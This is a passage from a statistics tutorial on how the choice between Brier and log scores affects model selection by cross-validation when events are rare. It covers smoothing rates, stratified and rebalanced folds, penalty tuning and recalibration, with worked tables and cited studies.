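The loss used to fit the models in step 2 can differ from the score used to select one in step 4. For example, we can fit logistic regressions by maximum likelihood, which minimizes the log score, and then choose between them on the Brier score. Changing the selection score affects only which candidate we select, not the candidates' forecasts. *A Statistical and Machine Learning Framework for Quantifying Offensive Impact* (2026), a study of shots in professional box lacrosse, used the log score as its main selection measure and calculated the Brier score from the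 same held-out forecasts. *BKP* (2025) describes an R package that lets users choose either score for leave-one-out tuning.

### Choosing how much to smooth a rate

Suppose an event happened k times in n cases, and we estimate its probability as

(k + a)/(n + 2a).

With a = 1, this is the Laplace correction, and larger values of a smooth more. We choose a by leave-one-out cross-validation.

If we leave out an event, k − 1 events remain among n − 1 cases, so the forecast for the missing case is (k − 1 + a)/(n − 1 + 2a). If we leave out a non-event, the forecast is (k + a)/(n − 1 + 2a). Adding up the losses gives a total Brier score of

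[k(n − k + a)² + (n − k)(k + a)²]/(n − 1 + 2a)²

and a total log score of

n ln(n − 1 + 2a) − k ln(k − 1 + a) − (n − k) ln(n − k − 1 + a).

The table shows the results for one event in 1,000 cases.

| a | Final estimate | Total Brier score | Total log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | 1.00100 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 0.110% | 1.00101 | 10.31 |
| 1 | 0.200% | 1.00199 | 8.91 |
| 5 | 0.594% | 1.02544 | 11.27 |

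With a = 0, the rate fitted without the event is zero, so the event's log score is infinite. Raising a to 1 reduces that score to 6.9 and adds only 1.0 to the total for the 999 non-events. The same change lowers the event's Brier score only from 1 to 0.998 and raises the total for the non-events from 0.001 to 0.004.

Setting the derivatives of the two totals to zero gives an exact answer. For a rare event that happened at least once, the Brier score selects a = d and the log score selects a = 1 + d, where

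d = 2k(n − k)/(n(n − 1) − 4k(n − k)).

This is about 2k/n, or 0.002 in the example. The log score therefore always selects a value exactly 1 higher than the Brier score, which is nearly the same as adding one event to the count. That doubles the estimate if there was one event, raises it by about 10% if there were ten, and hardly changes it if there were hundreds.

The value of a selected under each score is sensible by that score's own standard. If the true probability is p, the expected squared error of the estimate is lowest when a is 2p(1 − p)/(1 − 2p)². For p = 0.1%, this is also about 0.002. The expected log score is lowest when a is close to 1 if we expect several events, and about 0.55 if we expect only one.

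Neither score can make up for a lack of events. If the event never happened, both lead to a = 0 and a forecast of zero. If it happened once, a candidate that always forecasts zero has a total Brier score of 1, which is better than the total for any value of a. Clipping can also change the value of a selected with the log score. With a limit of 0.1%, that value is a = 0 in the example, because clipping already keeps the forecasts above zero, as smoothing would.

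### Empty folds and stratification

If there are 5 events in 1,000 cases, at least five of ten cross-validation folds contain no events. With random folds, the average number without events is 5.9. In a fold without events, the candidate with the lowest forecasts scores best under either score.

Counting the folds each candidate wins is a bad way to choose between candidates. Suppose one always forecasts 0.5%, which is the observed rate, and another always forecasts 0.05%. The first has the better average Brier and log scores over all the cases. But the second wins every fold with no events, and in about 70% of random splits it wins more folds than the first.

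Averaging over all the cases avoids this problem. For the Brier and log scores, this gives the same result as averaging the scores of equally sized folds. The two methods can differ for skill scores, which can't be calculated in a fold without events if the reference is that fold's own event rate.

Stratification spreads the events across folds as evenly as possible, but with five events and ten folds, five folds will still have none. Using five folds would put one event in each. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) used five folds with the faulty examples divided evenly, and notes that this requires at least five faults.

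Stratification also keeps the event rate similar across training sets. Without it, setting aside an event lowers the rate in the remaining data. Austin, Pe'er and Korem call this distributional bias in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024). They measured its effect mainly on the c-statistic, the chance that a randomly chosen event got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event. On random data, where the c-statistic should be 0.5, penalized logistic regression averaged 0.23 under leave-one-out cross-validation.

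Leave-one-out cross-validation biases the Brier score much less than the c-statistic. Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2023), in *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias*, simulated datasets with 50 or 100 cases and event rates of 25% or 50%. Leave-one-out estimates of the Brier score were nearly unbiased, while estimates of the c-statistic were up to 0.274 too low on average. The c-statistic is calculated by comparing forecasts from models with different training sets. The Brier and log scores are calculated separately for each forecast and then averaged, although the study did not test the log score.

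Austin and colleagues propose rebalanced leave-one-out cross-validation, which, each time a case is held out, also removes a random case with the opposite outcome from the training set. The next table shows how this method and stratification affect the selected value of a in the smoothing example, for 5 events in 1,000 cases.

| Design | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | 0.01 | 1.01 |
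| Rebalanced leave-one-out | 1 | 1 |
| Five stratified folds | 0 | 0 |
| Random training-set sizes | 0.01 | 0.2 |

In the second and third designs, every training set has the same number of events, so every case gets the same forecast. Any strictly proper score is best when that forecast equals the observed rate, 0.5%. The stratified training sets have 4 events in 800 cases, which is 0.5%, so both scores select no smoothing. The rebalanced training sets have 4 events in 998 cases, so both scores select a = 1, which makes up for the missing event and brings the forecast to 0.5%.

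The scores agree because of the design, so their agreement is not evidence of how well either value would forecast new cases. Exact stratification hides the uncertainty in the base rate, because the held-out rate always matches the training rate. Stratification can still be useful for larger models, where the main concern is usually how well the predictors separate cases. Rebalancing fails if there is only one event, because no training set would contain it.

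### Random training-set sizes and splits by time

The last row of the table uses what Gneiting and Raftery call random-fold cross-validation. For each held-out case, it averages the log score over random training sets of zero to n − 1 cases. Summed over all cases, these averages equal the total log score from forecasting the cases one at a time, each from the cases before it, averaged over every possible order. For a Bayesian forecast, this average is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the entire record.

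Gneiting and Raftery said their results suggested that cross-validation with random training sets corresponds to a proper scoring rule as the number of sets grows. They knew of no such result for leave-one-out or ten-fold cross-validation. They also conjectured that other proper scores could replace the log score.

The smoothed rate is a Bayesian forecast, so the equality is exact in this example. Even so, the method selects a = 0.2, while leaving out one case selects a = 1.01, because the method also scores forecasts from very small training sets. After ten cases without an event, a = 1 gives a forecast of 8.3%, compared with 1.9% for a = 0.2. Leaving out one case is more relevant if we want the best estimate from all 1,000 cases, whether or not the method as a whole corresponds to a proper score.

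Someone who will use a model to forecast should usually train it on earlier cases and test it on later ones. Random folds can put one flood in the training set and another from the same storm in the test set, so the test overstates how well the model forecasts. But when the data are split by time, early training sets may contain almost no events, and a short test period may contain none. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026), which covers 45 classification tasks whose outcomes occur at unequal rates, lists the lack of a test over time among its limitations.

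Repeating cross-validation with new random folds makes the score depend less on how events happen to be assigned to folds. Geroldinger and colleagues repeated five-fold cross-validation 40 times for this reason. But every repetition reuses the same events, so repeating can't reduce the uncertainty caused by having only a few events.

### Tuning penalties with few events

In a larger model, a penalty does what *a* does in the smoothing example. *To tune or not to tune* (Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) shows how unstable the choice of penalty can be, using two datasets of 100 cases each with a single yes/no risk factor. In both, 80 cases have the risk factor, and 9 of these have the event. Among the other 20 cases, the first dataset has no events and the second has one.

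They fitted ridge logistic regression and chose the penalty by the leave-one-out log score. This selected the smallest allowed penalty in the first dataset and the largest in the second. The table compares these two extremes under both scores. With no shrinkage, each group's forecast is its own event rate, and with full shrinkage, both groups get the overall rate.

| Dataset | Log, no shrinkage | Log, full shrinkage | Brier, no shrinkage | Brier, full shrinkage |
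|---|---|---|---|---|
| No event in the smaller group | 29.2 | 31.3 | 8.19 | 8.36 |
| One event in the smaller group | infinite | 33.6 | 9.24 | 9.18 |

A single case reverses the choice under both scores, so switching to the Brier score doesn't solve the problem. If we also allow forecasts between the two extremes, choosing by Brier score moves them about a tenth of the way to the overall rate in the first dataset and nearly all the way in the second.

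Šinkovec and colleagues then generated 500 datasets in the same way. The log score selected the smallest penalty in 42% of them and the largest in 38%. With the risks they used, the smaller group has no events about 40% of the time and exactly one about 37% of the time. The selected penalty therefore seems to have depended mostly on whether that group had zero events or one.

The resulting forecasts were often far too extreme or far too close together. The calibration slope, which measures this, is 1 for a well-calibrated model, below 1 if the forecasts are too extreme, and above 1 if they are too close together. The middle half of the slopes ran from 0.07 to 18.4 for the tuned models, but only from 0.6 to 1.6 for models with a penalty fixed in advance.

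Their main simulations covered 88 settings, with 100 to 1,000 cases and event rates of 10% or 25%. The penalties that cross-validation selected were mostly negatively correlated with the ones that would have worked best. Cross-validation still generally gave the most accurate probabilities when the data included irrelevant predictors, but a fixed penalty did better when every predictor mattered and the effects were strong.

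For small or sparse datasets, Šinkovec and colleagues recommend fixing the penalty based on what effects are plausible, such as a 95% chance that a predictor multiplies the odds of the event by something between 1/4 and 4. This advice seems even more relevant to rarer events. Their smallest datasets averaged 10 events, and a dataset with a 0.1% event rate needs 10,000 cases to have that many.

Unlike that study, an earlier one tuned penalties by the Brier score. *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation* (Šinkovec, Geroldinger and colleagues, 2020) used data on 79 patients with endometrial cancer, 49 of whom had high-grade tumours. The next table shows the penalties that the two scores selected.

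| Model | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One predictor | 0 | 0.02 |
| Three predictors | 1.55 | 0 |

The Brier score selected a stronger penalty than the log score in the model with one predictor, but a weaker one in the model with three. In both models, one coefficient was infinite without a penalty. The Brier score therefore doesn't always select the weaker penalty, although it does in the smoothing example. Šinkovec and colleagues say that it tends to select too much shrinkage in realistic settings. High-grade tumours were common in these data, so the example isn't much evidence of how often the two scores would disagree for rare events.

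### When should both scores select the same model?

Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, proved that every proper score ranks two forecasts in the same order in the long run if three conditions hold:

- One forecaster has all the information that the other has, and more.
- Both models are correctly specified, meaning that they have the right form for the information they use.
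- Neither model has any estimation error.

Across all the yes/no events to which the less informed forecaster gives a probability of q, the better informed forecaster gives various probabilities p, which average q. Forecasting q instead of p adds the excess loss, which is positive under every strictly proper score whenever p and q differ, so the better informed forecaster scores better under all of them.

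If any of the conditions fails, the two scores may rank models differently. Suppose 5% of cases have an average risk of 10%, and the other 95% have an average risk of 0.1%. One model splits the first group equally into risks of 8% and 12% but gives everyone in the second 0.1%. Another gives everyone in the first group 10% but splits the second equally into risks of 0.01% and 0.19%. Both models are perfectly calibrated but use different information. Compared with forecasting the average risk for each group, the first model improves the expected Brier score by 0.00002 and the second by less than 0.000001. The first improves the expected log score by 0.00011 and the second by 0.00047. Even with unlimited data, cross-validation would select the first model under the Brier score and the second under the log score.

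When a model has the wrong form, the loss used to fit it also matters. Patton gives the example of a forecaster who fits a straight line to a curved relationship. A loss that puts more weight on errors at low forecasts produces a flatter line, which fits better for low forecasts and worse elsewhere. But fitting and selecting with the same loss isn't always best in small samples, because another fitting method may give more stable estimates. So it can make sense to fit by maximum likelihood even when selecting the model by Brier score.

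Estimation error can also reverse a ranking. In one simulation, Patton compared a larger model of the right form with a simpler one that left out useful information, fitting both to only 36 observations. The larger model did better under squared error, but the simpler one did better under some other losses that also reward honest forecasts. These were forecasts of a continuous quantity, but estimation error causes the same problem in the smoothing example. It is the only cause there, because every value of *a* gives the right answer with unlimited data.

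The two scores are therefore most likely to agree when there are many events, the models fit well, and one model's predictors include all of the other's. If they still disagree with plenty of data, it is worth checking where the forecasts differ. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter* (Barendse and Patton, 2021) develops tests that compare forecasts across a family of losses, which helps if the choice of loss is hard to justify.

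### Selecting a model before recalibrating it

A model that separates cases well can score poorly because it is badly calibrated. If we plan to recalibrate the selected model, choosing by scores from before recalibration may reject the best candidate.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in neural networks. These models learn in repeated passes through the training data, called epochs, and developers often keep the version with the best log score on separate validation data. The paper divides the expected loss into calibration error, which the best possible recalibration would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. The two errors are often lowest at different epochs, so choosing the epoch with the best log score is a compromise between them.

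Berta and colleagues instead recalibrate after every epoch and keep the version with the best log score after recalibration. They use temperature scaling, which for a yes/no event multiplies all the log-odds by the same number. The table shows average log scores on test data for ten training runs of one network on three sets of images. The researchers recalibrated all the final models, so the rows differ only in the method of choosing the epoch.

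| Score used to choose the epoch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.161 | 1.015 | 0.120 |
| Brier score | 0.154 | 1.014 | 0.118 |
| Log score after recalibration | 0.154 | 0.983 | 0.119 |

On CIFAR-10, choosing models by the Brier score led to a better final log score than choosing them by the log score itself. Berta and colleagues explain that the Brier score reacts less to sharp changes in calibration during training, and suggest it for people who don't want to recalibrate after every epoch. But the advantage was small, and with a larger network on CIFAR-100, choosing by the Brier score did slightly worse than choosing by the log score (0.803 against 0.798).

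They also tested 196 tabular datasets. The benefit of selecting after recalibration became clear only at about 10,000 cases, including 1,600 for validation. If an event has a probability of 0.1%, 1,600 cases would contain only one or two events, too few to recalibrate a model reliably. Temperature scaling also needs an extra term to adjust the overall event rate when one outcome is much more common. For rare events, it would be safer to fit the recalibration on some folds and score it on others, although Berta and colleagues found this unnecessary when fitting a single parameter to larger validation sets.

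### Switching scores because a model gives negative forecasts

If one candidate is a linear probability model, some of its held-out forecasts may be negative, and the log score is then undefined. Switching to the Brier score makes the comparison possible, but it also changes how heavily each error counts for all the other candidates.

In the earlier example where Anna overestimated the 0.1% risks and Ben overestimated the 10% ones, the log score selects Ben. If we add a linear model with a few negative forecasts and switch to the Brier score to include it, Anna ranks above Ben, even though their forecasts haven't changed and the linear model may not win.

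The alternative is to repair the linear model and keep the log score. The repair has to be part of the candidate, so we apply it separately in each round of cross-validation:

1. Fit the linear model to the training folds.
2. Calculate the base rate from the same folds.
3. Set any held-out forecast below 0 to 0, and any above 1 to 1.
4. Mix the result with the base rate, for example with a weight of 1%.
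5. Calculate the log score of the repaired forecasts.

In the earlier linear model example with a base rate of 1%, this raises the lowest forecast to 0.01%. If we then add one event at x = 0, where the original forecast was negative, the repaired model's average log score is about 0.057. That is close to the logistic model's 0.055 and better than the 0.061 for a constant forecast of 1%.

The result also depends on the weight. With a weight of 0.01% instead of 1%, the repaired model would score about 0.061, no better than the constant forecast. We should fix the weight in advance or choose it by a second round of cross-validation within the training folds, because choosing it after seeing the held-out outcomes would give the linear model an unfair advantage. If the repaired model wins, anyone who uses it has to apply the same repair, because cross-validation tested the model with the repair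 included.

The Brier score is reasonable if its weighting of errors suits the people who will use the forecasts. It would then have been the right score even before anyone proposed the linear model. Setting the negative forecasts to zero before scoring is still worthwhile.
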